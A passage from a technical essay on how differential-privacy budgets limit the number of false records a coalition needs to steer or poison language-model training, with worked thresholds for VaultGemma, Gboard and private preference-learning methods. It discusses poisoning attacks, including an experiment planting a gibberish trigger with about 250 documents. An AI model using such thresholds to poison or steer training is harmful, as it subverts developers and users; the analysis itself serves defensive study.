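The first condition matters most when the coalition wants an outcome that is otherwise rare, and the second when it wants near-certainty. Both matter when a coalition wants to raise a chance from 1% to 99%, so the link-by-link threshold of 79 records is close to the sum of the 40 needed to get from 1% to 50% and the 40 needed to get from 50% to 99%.

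These sizes scale with 1/ε, apart from rounding. At ε = 1, going from one in a million to 50% takes at least 14 records instead of 132, and a single record may be enough to go from 30% to 60%.

With Gaussian noise, rarity protects less. The threshold size for a procedure with parameter μ is

k ≥ (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₀))/μ.

For the mechanism with μ = 0.268 in the previous section, this gives thresholds of 3 records to go from 30% to 60% and 18 to go from one in a million to 50%. The second threshold is six times the first, compared with about nineteen times under pure differential privacy at ε = 0.1. Each further tenfold drop in the starting probability adds fewer records than the last under the Gaussian guarantee, but always the same number under the pure one.

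A probability threshold may also be the wrong test if the stakes are high. Suppose a hidden flaw in the model would be worth £1 billion to a coalition and has a one-in-a-million chance of arising from honest data. At ε = 0.1, the coalition would need 132 false ratings for an even chance of producing the flaw. With 40, the probability stays below one in 18,000, but the coalition's expected gain may still rise from £1,000 to almost £55,000.

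### Poisoning as a cost to reduce

Ma and colleagues derived thresholds of this kind for a broader range of aims than making one behaviour likely. Their attacker assigns each model a cost C, with lower costs for models that better serve the attack, and tries to reduce the expected cost J. If C is never negative, k altered records can't reduce J below e^(−kε) times its original value. If C is never positive, meaning the attacker collects rewards, k altered records can make J at most e^(kε) times as negative. An attacker who wants to improve J by a factor of τ must therefore alter at least ln(τ)/ε records, rounded up.

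Both threshold conditions above are special cases of the theorem. Setting the cost to −1 when the model recommends the fund and 0 otherwise gives the condition on the behaviour, and setting it to 1 when the model does not recommend the fund and 0 otherwise gives the condition on the behaviour's absence.

In one of their examples, the attacker wants training to produce parameters close to those of a chosen model, and so tries to minimize half the squared distance between the two sets of parameters. At ε = 0.1, halving the expected value of this quantity requires changing at least 7 records, and reducing it to a hundredth requires changing at least 47. If the expected value is positive to begin with, no finite number of changes can reduce it to zero. In another example, the attacker wants the model to make large errors on chosen test questions. These errors have no upper limit, but the theorem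 still caps how far changing k records can raise their average.

With a positive δ, the theorem needs an extra assumption that C lies within fixed limits, since an event of probability δ could otherwise carry an unlimited cost. Applied to the probability of a behaviour, the result is

k ≥ (1/ε) × ln((p₁ + a)/(p₀ + a)), where a = δ/(e^ε − 1).

The quantity a limits how much a behaviour's rarity can raise the threshold. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, a is about one in 10,500. The threshold for raising a behaviour from an honest probability of one in a million to 50% falls from 132 records to 86, the same as for a behaviour that honest data would never produce. The thresholds for going from 30% to 60% and from 1% to 50% remain at 7 and 40. A developer worried about very rare behaviours therefore needs a δ well below ε times the probability of the behaviour. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the threshold for the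 one-in-a-million behaviour returns to 132.

Ma and colleagues point out that a positive δ also removes the guarantee that the attacker's cost can't reach zero.

### An upper limit only

These thresholds are lower limits on the size of a successful coalition. The guarantee rules out the stated change below the threshold, but a coalition that reaches the threshold may still have no way to bring the change about. A company that discarded all the ratings before training would satisfy any privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, the formula would still give a threshold of 7 records for a change from 30% to 60%, although no number of raters could have any effect. In the noisy vote count, by contrast, a coalition of ten achieves the largest shift possible. Experiments are needed to find where DP-SGD lies between these two extremes.

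The formula also requires p₀, the probability of the recommendation under honest ratings, which the company usually can't measure because it doesn't know which ratings are false. But it can use the bound in reverse to find a minimum for p₀. Suppose the company retrains many times on the ratings it received, and half of the resulting models recommend the fund. If at most ten ratings are false and ε = 0.1, honest ratings would have produced the recommendation with a probability of at least 18%, so a coalition of that size can't fully explain it.

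### If lying gains little, so does honesty

McSherry and Talwar presented differential privacy as a reason to report honestly. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, objected that it makes all reports nearly equally good for the person reporting. If no single rating has much effect, a rater loses little by telling the truth, but also loses little by lying or answering at random.

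They also showed that lying can be strictly the best choice. In their example, a seller of a digital product chooses between a price of 0.5 and a price of 1, and each buyer values the product at slightly more than 0.5 or slightly more than 1. The seller picks the price with the exponential mechanism, a private procedure from McSherry and Talwar that favours outcomes with higher scores. Here, the score is the revenue each price would bring in. A buyer who claims a low valuation makes the low price slightly more likely and loses nothing, because they can still buy at any price they can afford. Claiming a low valuation is therefore a dominant strategy. If all the buyers value the product at more than 1 and all of them lie, the seller will probably charge 0.5 and earn half the possible revenue. Xiao (2012) likewise argued that participants in some existing private mechanisms have no reason to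 report truthfully.

In the example, raters can have the effect of a coalition without anyone organising one. If 300 of the 10,000 raters happen to own shares in the fund, each has a small reason to favour it and no reason to refrain. The group privacy bound applies to them with k = 300, because k is the number of false records, whether or not the raters coordinated. If many people are tempted in the same direction, their total effect can be large even when each person's gain is limited to a small amount.

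Roth replies that honest reporting can become the better choice again if people's reports also determine what they themselves receive. The seller could use the bids to choose a price privately and then make each bid binding. Bidders who understated their valuation would risk missing a purchase they wanted, and those who overstated it would risk paying too much. The nearest equivalent in preference learning might be to tailor each rater's own chatbot to their ratings, so that people who lied would get the answers they claimed to prefer. This would do little to deter a coalition whose members open accounts only to submit ratings.

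### A lottery that punishes lies

Nissim and colleagues proposed a more general remedy. The organiser runs a differentially private mechanism with probability 1 − q. With probability q, the organiser instead picks an outcome at random and holds each person to the choice that would suit them best if their report were true. In the second case, a lie can't influence the outcome, so it can only leave the person who lied with a worse choice.

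The size of the punishment depends on two further numbers. The first, γ, is a loss that every possible lie would cause under at least one outcome. The second, p̃, is a lower limit on how often the random draw picks an outcome that exposes a given lie. Lying then costs at least q × p̃ × γ on average. It gains at most e^ε − 1 from the private mechanism, which is no more than 2ε if ε is at most 1. If

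q × p̃ × γ ≥ 2ε,

no individual profits from lying as long as everyone else is honest. If each person's best choice also depends only on their own circumstances and the outcome, honesty is best whatever the others do.

A pricing example from Nissim and Xiao shows how small the punishment can be. Each buyer values a product at a multiple of 0.01 between 0 and 1, and the second mechanism draws the price at random from the same range. A buyer who misstates their valuation loses at least 0.005 with a probability of at least 1%. If the second mechanism runs 10% of the time, the expected punishment is only 0.000005, so ε has to be below 0.0000025 to deter a buyer who cares only about the purchase. At that ε, an accuracy guarantee that holds in 99% of the private runs allows revenue to fall short of what the best single price would earn by about 7.4 million times the top price, so the remedy would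 need a market of many millions of buyers.

Nissim and colleagues consider only one liar at a time, but their argument extends to coalitions. Suppose a coalition has k members, with utilities between 0 and 1, and j of them lie. The private mechanism can raise each member's expected utility by at most e^(jε) − 1, so the total gain is at most k(e^(jε) − 1). The j liars together lose at least j × q × p̃ × γ, provided that each person's best choice doesn't depend on other people's circumstances. The gain per liar is largest when all k members lie, so the lottery deters the coalition, even with side payments among its members, if

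q × p̃ × γ ≥ e^(kε) − 1.

The left side can't exceed 1, so this condition fails for any coalition larger than 0.69/ε. At ε = 0.1, no choice of lottery satisfies it for 7 people. In practice it fails for much smaller coalitions. Nissim and colleagues set q so that the punishment equals 2ε, to run the arbitrary second mechanism as rarely as possible. That is enough for one liar, but two liars require a punishment of e^(2ε) − 1, which is always slightly more than 2ε. Protection against larger coalitions requires a more frequent lottery or a smaller ε.

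The remedy is also hard to transfer to model training. Nissim and colleagues require that any two kinds of participant would respond differently to at least one outcome, but a rater might not make any later choice that the company could control. They also need the number of possible outcomes to grow slowly enough relative to the number of participants, but training can produce an enormous number of models.

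Outside money makes a coalition harder to deter. The fund's managers submit no ratings, so the company can't punish them through the lottery, and they can compensate raters who are punished. To deter such a coalition, the company would have to make the punishment for each false rating large enough to match the managers' stake as well as the raters' own.

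## Which coalition sizes do the budgets used to train and fine-tune language models constrain?

To find a threshold size for a real model, we need its ε and δ, the type of record that the guarantee protects, and the number of records. Google has published most of this information for several of its models.

The largest of them is VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. Google used DP-SGD throughout its pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large, varied collection of text. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a budget of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words and word fragments). The 13 trillion tokens of training data would fill about 12.7 billion such sequences.

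Researchers who make only the fine-tuning private often allow a larger ε. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes on Wikipedia with ε = 8 and ε = 16. Each document is a record, and δ is n^(−1.1) for a dataset of n records. In *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) consider budgets from ε = 1 to ε = 8, with δ = 10⁻⁶. They fine-tune a model on texts from bioRxiv, an archive of biology preprints, to generate artificial ones.

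Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses much smaller language models to suggest and correct words. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) lists launched models with ε between 1.23 and 11.58, all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Here a record is everything one device contributes. The paper also estimates how many devices use each language, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) gives further estimates.

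The table gives the threshold size for raising an outcome's probability from 1% to 50%. The first threshold uses only ε and δ, and the second assumes a Gaussian curve. The last column gives the second threshold as a share of all records.

| Model | Record | ε | δ | Number of records | Threshold from ε and δ | Gaussian threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint fine-tuning | Text with its attributes | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | n | 4 | 10 | 10 in n |
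| Preprint fine-tuning | Text with its attributes | 8 | 10⁻⁶ | n | 1 | 2 | 2 in n |
| Wikipedia fine-tuning | Document | 8 | n^(−1.1) | n | 1 | 2 | 2 in n |
| Wikipedia fine-tuning | Document | 16 | n^(−1.1) | n | 1 | 1 | 1 in n |
| VaultGemma | Sequence | 2.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 12.7 billion | 2 | 8 | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| Gboard, Brazil | Device | 1.23 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 16.6 million | 4 | 12 | 1 in 1.4 million |
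| Gboard, Indonesia | Device | 2.74 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.9 million | 2 | 6 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Gboard, Spain | Device | 4 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.21 million | 1 | 4 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Gboard, Portugal | Device | 8.19 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.83 million | 1 | 2 | 1 in 415,000 |
| Gboard, Mexico | Device | 11.58 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.96 million | 1 | 2 | 1 in 5 million |

For six of the ten budgets, ε and δ alone can't rule out that a single record causes the whole change. The Brazilian keyboard model has the highest threshold, with the Gaussian bound ruling out the change for coalitions of up to 11 devices. The Wikipedia thresholds are the same for any n between a thousand and ten million, because δ has little effect on them.

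All these thresholds count records the coalition adds to the data. Replacing an honest record counts as two changes, so the Gaussian threshold for replacements is only 6 devices for the Brazilian model and 4 sequences for VaultGemma.

The Gaussian column is more reliable for Gboard than for the other models. Gboard's training adds Gaussian noise without relying on random sampling, and Google publishes the zero-concentrated parameter ρ as well as ε. For the Brazilian model, ρ is 0.022, so μ = √(2ρ) ≈ 0.21, and this value of μ holds along the whole curve. For the other models, the column treats a single published pair as if it came from a Gaussian mechanism, so the threshold is an estimate that could be too high or too low.

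### VaultGemma's threshold, step by step

With ε = 2.0, each added sequence can multiply a small probability by at most e² ≈ 7.39. One sequence can raise a probability of 1% to at most 7.4%, and two can raise it to at most 54.6%. The additive term is negligible. The threshold calculated from ε and δ is a coalition of two sequences.

For the Gaussian threshold, we first need the μ of a Gaussian mechanism with the same budget. The two are related by

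δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε × Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

Setting ε = 2.0 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives μ ≈ 0.331. Raising an outcome's probability from 1% to 50% takes a shift of 2.326 standard deviations on the normal curve. A coalition with k sequences can produce a shift of up to k × 0.331, which reaches 2.326 at k = 7.02. Seven sequences can raise the probability to 49.7% and eight to 62.7%, so the threshold is 8.

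But VaultGemma's curve probably isn't Gaussian. Sinha and colleagues trained it for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of σ = 0.614. If the run drew on all 12.7 billion sequences, each had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a given batch and was used about four times during training. Each step adds little noise, so there is a tiny chance that one of those four uses leaves an obvious trace. Because δ is one in nine billion, ε has to account for such rare events, but a rise from 1% to 50% depends mainly on ordinary runs.

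We can estimate the effect on ordinary runs from the training settings. The approximation used earlier for a group's μ, kq√T/σ, works when σ is large. For a small σ, it becomes

μ ≈ kq√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

which is about 0.047k for VaultGemma. By this estimate, the threshold is around 50 sequences instead of 8.

Neither figure is proven, since the published pair alone proves only that one sequence is too few. Google could replace both estimates with a proof by applying the direct group analysis in Ganesh to its training settings. Even if the threshold were 50 sequences, that would be only one in every 250 million sequences in the training data.

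### One person can be a large group

A single contributor who supplies 50 sequences counts as a group of 50 under VaultGemma's guarantee. Fifty sequences contain about 51,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

How Google prepared the data can enlarge the group further. Sinha and colleagues explain that the training mixture may include a document up to seven times, although the number is below three for most sources. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. A single document of 5,000 tokens, included seven times, fills about 34 sequences, which is well above the threshold of 8 and not far below the estimate of 50. Packing can also shrink the group, because several short posts that end up in the same sequence count as one record.

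Sinha and McKenna (2025), announcing *VaultGemma*, call the sequence a natural unit for this mixture of sources, but add that a user-level guarantee would be better where developers can clearly match data to users. Under the sequence-level guarantee, they write, the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally provide information that many sequences contain. A coalition that repeats a claim across many web pages relies on the same repetition that lets the model learn ordinary facts.

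Tests of memorisation show that repetition makes a difference. Sinha and colleagues took about a million passages from across the training data, gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the continuations exactly. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google trained from a similar recipe without differential privacy, reproduced 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B, a non-private model of about VaultGemma's size, reproduced 10.7%.

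Private training therefore reduced the memorisation of repeated text by about 30%. The result doesn't reveal the true threshold, because Diwan and colleagues know how often each passage appears in the Pile but not in VaultGemma's own data. Nobody was trying to steer the model, either. The result does confirm that finding no memorisation in a random sample of passages is weak evidence about text that many records share.

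### How user-level training works

A user-level guarantee removes the advantage of supplying more text. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) explains that Google chose this guarantee over the more common one, which covers single training examples. Gboard's models are trained by federated learning, in which phones do part of the training and send back changes to the model instead of the text.

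In the configuration that Xu and colleagues describe, the server sends the current model to at least 6,500 phones in each round. Each phone trains the model on its owner's text and computes the total change in the parameters. If the change is longer than C, the phone shrinks it to length C, just as DP-SGD clips the gradient of a single record. The server sums the clipped changes and adds noise with a standard deviation of 7C. Each participant sends one change of length at most C per round, whether they typed ten messages or 10,000.

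A phone could still gain influence by taking part in many rounds. Google therefore uses a timer that prevents a phone from rejoining for a set period, between two and six days in the runs that Xu and colleagues report. In most of their models, a phone could take part between three and eight times over all of training. The privacy accounting covers all these rounds together.

Gboard can't rely on random sampling to strengthen its guarantee, as DP-SGD does, because a phone is available to the server only when it is charging and connected to a suitable network. Instead, it uses DP-FTRL, which adds noise to the running total of changes so far. The noise is correlated across rounds so that part of the noise added in one round cancels out later, which keeps the total accurate enough to learn from.

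The guarantee applies per device, so someone with three phones counts as three records. A coalition could increase its size by setting up extra devices.

In the algorithm that Xu and colleagues publish, each phone clips its own change to the model, and they state that the guarantee holds for well-behaved clients. An honest user's phone can protect that user's privacy by following the algorithm, but steering is limited only if the coalition's phones follow it too. The thresholds for Gboard therefore apply to people who type misleading text into an unmodified keyboard. To cover modified software, the server would have to enforce the clipping, which is harder for the two models where Google also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the changes.

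### What a user-level guarantee costs

User-level training needs many participants. Xu and colleagues compared runs with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 to runs with 6,500 phones per round and a multiplier of 7. The models were about equally accurate because the noise and the honest signal both grew thirteenfold. Each phone's influence did not grow, so it was about thirteen times smaller relative to the noise.

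A strong privacy guarantee is harder to achieve with a small population of phones. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, a phone has to return after at most 153 rounds on average, and Xu and colleagues conclude that this makes a strong guarantee difficult to achieve over 3,000 rounds. Portugal has about 0.83 million devices and Brazil has 16.6 million, which helps explain why their models have ε = 8.19 and ε = 1.23. At these values, a coalition of two could be large enough to steer the Portuguese model, while the bound rules out the same change in the Brazilian model for any coalition smaller than 12.

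The benefits diminish even in a large population. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* reports an experiment in which Google increased the number of Brazilian phones per round from 6,500 to 12,000 and raised the noise multiplier from 8.7 to 16.1. Because each round used more phones, a phone could take part twice instead of once. The value of ρ fell from 0.0223 to 0.0140, which raises the threshold only from 12 devices to 14.

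Google has nevertheless strengthened its privacy guarantees. Its first production model with a formal guarantee, launched for Spanish in February 2022, had ρ = 0.81 and a threshold of 2 devices. A later model, which corrects and suggests words in Spain, has ρ = 0.202 and a threshold of 4. By May 2025, Google had replaced all of Gboard's federated language models with private ones.

### Capping each person at K records

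Developers who hold all the data on their own servers can get a user-level guarantee more simply, by limiting how many records they keep from each person. According to Ganev and colleagues, they usually keep one record per user, chosen at random. A guarantee for one record is then also a guarantee for one person. However, discarding each person's other records biases the data.

The alternative is to keep up to K records per person and treat each person as a group of K. With Gaussian noise, this multiplies μ by K. Ganev and colleagues point out that restoring the original guarantee requires K times as much noise.

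A Gaussian mechanism with their budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ has μ ≈ 0.237. The table shows how many people acting as a coalition could raise a probability from 1% to 50% under different caps if the developer adds no noise to compensate.

| Cap K | μ for one person | Threshold in people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.237 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 1 |

The cap makes a threshold counted in people meaningful, because without it one person could submit all ten false records. It doesn't increase the number of false records that the guarantee can withstand.

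Ganev and colleagues also show that a developer can set the noise for one group size and then report the exact guarantee for other sizes, though some methods of selecting categories allow this only for smaller groups. A developer could therefore publish limits for coalitions of 2, 5 or 20 people, and outsiders would not have to guess from a single value of ε how the limit changes with coalition size.

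Capping is harder when a record, such as an email thread or a group chat, belongs to several people. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) treats each record as a link between all its users. Its algorithm tries to keep as many records as possible while ensuring that no user is linked to more than b of them. If a coalition member adds a conversation with an honest user and the algorithm keeps it, that conversation counts toward the honest user's limit and may displace one of their other records. A bound based only on the number of false records would not account for the displaced ones.

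### Influence that the budget doesn't cover

A private fine-tuning budget doesn't limit what a coalition can do through the pretraining data. The fine-tuning guarantee compares only runs that start from the same base model, so it doesn't limit any preference for a product that the base model has already learned from a coalition's web pages. Sinha and colleagues make the same point about privacy, noting that a model may have memorised personal information before private fine-tuning begins and that the fine-tuning doesn't erase it.

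This gap affects Gboard too. Xu and colleagues pretrained each model on half of a multilingual collection of public web pages, which reduced the number of private training rounds needed to reach a given accuracy by about 1,000. Fewer rounds mean a smaller ρ, so Google obtained a stronger limit on what people can do through their keyboards. But it did so by relying more on web pages, and the guarantee doesn't constrain the people who write those.

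Choices made before or between training runs can also fall outside the budget. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to the sequences that result after Google selects and packs documents. If the packing places documents one after another, inserting a new document near the start could move the boundaries of many later sequences, so the datasets with and without it would differ in far more than one record. Selection creates a similar problem whenever the decision to keep one document depends on which others are present. Xu and colleagues state that they don't account for a modest amount of tuning, in which developers try different training settings.

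Repeated releases also weaken the limit, because the values of ρ add up when the same people contribute to several models. In 2023, Spanish phones contributed to a model for predicting the next word, with ρ = 0.35, and to another for ranking possible words, with ρ = 0.89. For an outcome that depends on both models, ρ is 1.24.

Retraining gives a coalition more chances to steer a model. If Google trained the Brazilian model four times on the same devices, each time with ρ = 0.022, the total ρ would be 0.088, and μ would double from 0.21 to 0.42. If honest data gave a 1% chance that at least one of the four models showed some behaviour, the threshold for raising that chance to 50% would be 6 devices, compared with 12 for a single training run. A coalition that cares about only one of the four models gains nothing from the others, unless Google uses them to train that model.

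Synthetic data can make these connections hard to follow. A developer can train any number of models on one privately generated dataset without using more of the budget, because that training is post-processing. Generating a second dataset from the same people's records does use more. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracking each synthetic dataset's lineage, meaning where it came from and where developers have used it.

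All the models in the first table are small by current standards, including VaultGemma, which Google described as the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. The newer Gboard models have about 6.4 million parameters. None of the budgets covers a leading commercial chatbot. Outsiders can't calculate a threshold for a chatbot unless its developer publishes ε, δ and the privacy unit for every stage of training.

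### Coalitions of 250 documents

Experiments on non-private models give a sense of how many records a coalition might need. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added documents to the pretraining data of models of several sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to make them produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest.

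VaultGemma's guarantee can't rule out an attack with 250 documents. If each document fell into a different sequence, k would be 250, which is five times the more generous estimate of the threshold and about thirty times the other. Clipping and noise may make the behaviour harder to plant than the bound requires, so 250 documents might still fail.

The Brazilian Gboard model has a threshold of 12 devices, so its guarantee doesn't rule out success by 250 devices either. This comparison is looser because a device can hold far more text than a document, but clipping limits how much that text can change the model.

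For a Gaussian guarantee to prevent 250 added records from raising a 1% probability to 50%, μ would have to be less than 0.0093. At VaultGemma's δ, this corresponds to an ε of about 0.05, one fortieth of the published value. If the coalition replaced honest records instead of adding records, ε would have to be about half that, 0.025.

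## Which coalition sizes do the budgets used in preference learning constrain?

In preference learning, the threshold coalition size depends on how much randomness the developer adds and where. The developer can add it to the training of the reward model, to the training of the chatbot itself, or to the raters' answers before training starts.

Private training of the reward model limits how far one comparison can change its scores. The same limit applies to a chatbot that then learns only from those scores, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and colleagues (2023) made every stage of RLHF private and trained each on a separate part of the data. On a task of writing positive film reviews, their model scored 3.20 at ε = 4, compared with 3.45 without privacy. By itself, a guarantee at ε = 4 would still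 allow a single record to raise a probability from 1% to 50%.

With direct preference optimisation, the developer has to apply DP-SGD to the chatbot itself. Each record is then a whole comparison, consisting of the prompt, the two answers, and the label marking the rater's preferred answer. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a model with three billion parameters, using 161,000 comparisons and ε = 16. Private training raised the probability of the human-preferred answer more than that of its rival in 55% of test comparisons, compared with 64% for non-private training and 50% for guessing. Private training also took six times as long. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports better results with a different private optimiser than with DP-SGD.

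Much of this noise protects text that may not need protecting. Developers often write the prompts themselves and generate the answers with a model, so the rater contributes only the label. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, therefore studied guarantees for labels alone. They covered a local version, where the developer sees only randomised labels, and a central version, where the developer holds the true labels and adds randomness later. Most recent methods build on label-only guarantees.

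### What a label-only guarantee leaves out

Under a label-only guarantee, two datasets are neighbours if they contain the same prompts and answers and differ in one label. This definition suits a company that pays raters to judge answers it has prepared. A false label then counts as one change, whereas under an add-or-remove guarantee it counts as two.

The guarantee doesn't limit people who also choose the text. Visitors to the French government platform type their own prompts, and a prompt can determine much of what the answers contain. Two datasets with different prompts aren't neighbours, so no value of ε for labels constrains what a coalition can achieve by choosing prompts.

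Jiang, Xiao and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on both answers in every comparison, with equal weight, before preference learning. This step uses none of the privacy budget because it ignores the labels. But if a coalition got its own claims into the answers, the model would learn from them however anyone voted, and the budget would not limit that influence.

Gao and Yang (2026) note in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* that real preference data often contain sensitive prompts and judgements, and they generate private synthetic comparisons instead. A guarantee must cover the whole comparison to limit steering through prompts.

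### Randomised response

The simplest label-only method is randomised response, which flips each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before training. At ε = 1, a vote for the investment fund stays unchanged with probability 73.1%, and a vote against it becomes a vote for it with probability 26.9%. The ratio of these probabilities is e, as the definition requires. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) points out that all later training is post-processing as long as it never uses the original labels. The developer can therefore train on the randomised labels any number of times without weakening the privacy guarantee.

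By the general formula, a coalition needs at least 4 labels to raise a probability from 1% to 50% at ε = 1. Randomised response allows a tighter bound because each label gets its own draw of noise, whereas all the votes in the noisy vote count shared one. The privacy parameter for a group of k labels therefore grows roughly with √k instead of k.

Suppose that six coalition members would honestly have voted against the fund. The probability that at least five of their six randomised labels favour the fund is 0.65% if they all tell the truth and 49% if they all lie. The most sensitive training procedure possible would recommend the fund whenever at least five labels favour it, and sometimes when exactly four do. It would recommend the fund with probability 1% if the members were honest and 51.5% if they lied. Five liars could raise the probability from 1% to at most 38%, so the threshold is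 six.

The gain is much larger when ε is small. The general threshold for this change is about 3.9/ε, while the threshold for randomised response approaches 5.4/ε². At ε = 0.1, the general threshold is 40 labels and the threshold for randomised response is about 540.

Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PROPS*, use a related result for a single rater who supplies k labels. The simple total for that rater is kε, but if we accept a small failure probability δ′, we can use

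kε² + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)).

For 100 labels at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001, this formula gives 5.8 instead of kε = 10. It also covers a coalition with 100 labels, because the noise is independent across labels however many people supplied them. At ε = 1 the formula never helps, because its first term already equals kε, but counting the flips directly still helps.

### Recovering the lost quality

Flipping more than a quarter of the labels makes them much harder to learn from. Teku and colleagues try to compensate by training in stages. They randomise all the labels, train a first model on half of them, and use it to label the other half. Each comparison in the second half now has two imperfect labels, one from randomised response and one from the model. They estimate the model's error rate from how often the two labels disagree, and combine the labels according to their reliability.

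With only two sources, this rule picks the more reliable one. If the first model errs less often than randomised response, its labels replace the human labels in the second half. A coalition's labels in that half then have almost no effect, but any influence it gained over the first model carries over to comparisons its members never saw. The original guarantee still limits the coalition's total influence, because these steps are all post-processing.

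Teku and colleagues tested budgets of ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on models with 355 million to about one billion parameters. At ε = 0.1, their method won or tied against plain randomised response in 47% to 72% of judgements, depending on the model and dataset. Against DP-SGD, the range was 55% to 81%. Because these percentages include ties, those near 50% don't establish an advantage.

PrivDPO, the method from Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, keeps more of the information in each comparison. In direct preference optimisation, a comparison pushes the model along a line that depends only on the text, towards one answer and away from the other. Let ψ be the size of the push towards the preferred answer. It lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the model comes to agree with the label. Reversing the label changes the push to ψ − 1. PrivDPO replaces ψ with

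- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

Training starts with ψ = 0.5. At ε = 1, PrivDPO turns this into a push of 1.08 towards the preferred answer with probability 73.1%, or a push of 1.08 the other way with probability 26.9%. The average is still 0.5. A reversed label produces the same two pushes with their probabilities swapped, so PrivDPO is equivalent to randomised response with a correction for the flips, and the same thresholds apply. Unlike randomised response, PrivDPO draws new random numbers each time it uses a comparison, so three passes over the data at ε = 1 would use ε = 3 in total. The experiments used one pass.

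On the 161,000 comparisons, the non-private version of the three-billion-parameter model favoured the human-preferred answer in 64.8% of test cases. PrivDPO reached 63.6% at ε = 1 and 59.4% at ε = 0.5, compared with 60.3% and 58.6% for plain randomised response. GPT-4.1 chose the private model's answers at ε = 0.5 over the non-private model's 48.7% of the time. For two other models of similar size, the figure was 40% to 43%. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues obtained similar results on datasets of 92,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and trained models with up to 32 billion parameters. Label privacy at ε = 1 therefore reduces quality only slightly, but it constrains only tiny coalitions.

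### Guarantees for each rater

A rater who labels many comparisons can exceed these thresholds alone. Randomised response can protect all m of a rater's labels together if it uses a budget of ε/m for each one. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with a fixed number of raters, the bound on this method's error grows with √m, so collecting more labels from each person makes the bound worse. For 50 labels per rater and ε = 8, the method has to flip 46% of the labels.

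Zhang and colleagues instead average the gradients from each rater's comparisons, so each rater contributes one vector per training step. Averages over many comparisons tend to be similar. The method privately checks that most of them are close together, drops the outliers, and adds noise in proportion to the remaining spread, which shrinks as the number of comparisons per rater, m, grows. Dropping outliers might also remove some coalition members with unusual votes, but the proof doesn't depend on that.

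Tests of the method used 2,500 raters with 10 comparisons each and 1,800 raters with 50 each, both at δ = 0.00001. In the second test, which involved summarising Reddit posts, a two-billion-parameter model's summaries beat those of the model it started from only 39% of the time at ε = 3 and 63% of the time at ε = 8. Of these two budgets, only ε = 3 can rule out steering by a single rater, but it made the summaries worse.

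The table shows the thresholds for raising a probability from 1% to 50%. The last column relies on the method randomising each label separately.

| Method | Record | ε | Threshold from the budget alone | Threshold with separate randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROPS | Label | 0.1 | 40 | about 540 |
| PROPS and PrivDPO | Label | 0.5 | 8 | 23 |
| PROPS and PrivDPO | Label | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | All of one rater's labels | 3 | 2 | – |
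| Zhang and colleagues | All of one rater's labels | 8 | 1 | – |
| DP-SGD on comparisons | Whole comparison | 16 | 1 | – |

If Zhang and colleagues' method used its whole privacy budget for Gaussian noise, the thresholds would be 4 raters at ε = 3 and 2 at ε = 8. These figures are only estimates because the method uses half the budget for the outlier check.

### Raters who skip the randomiser

All the thresholds for randomised response assume that the coalition's labels pass through the randomiser. If the flipping happens on the raters' own devices, a dishonest rater can skip it and send the label they want. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, showed that this gives the rater more influence than putting a false label through the randomiser.

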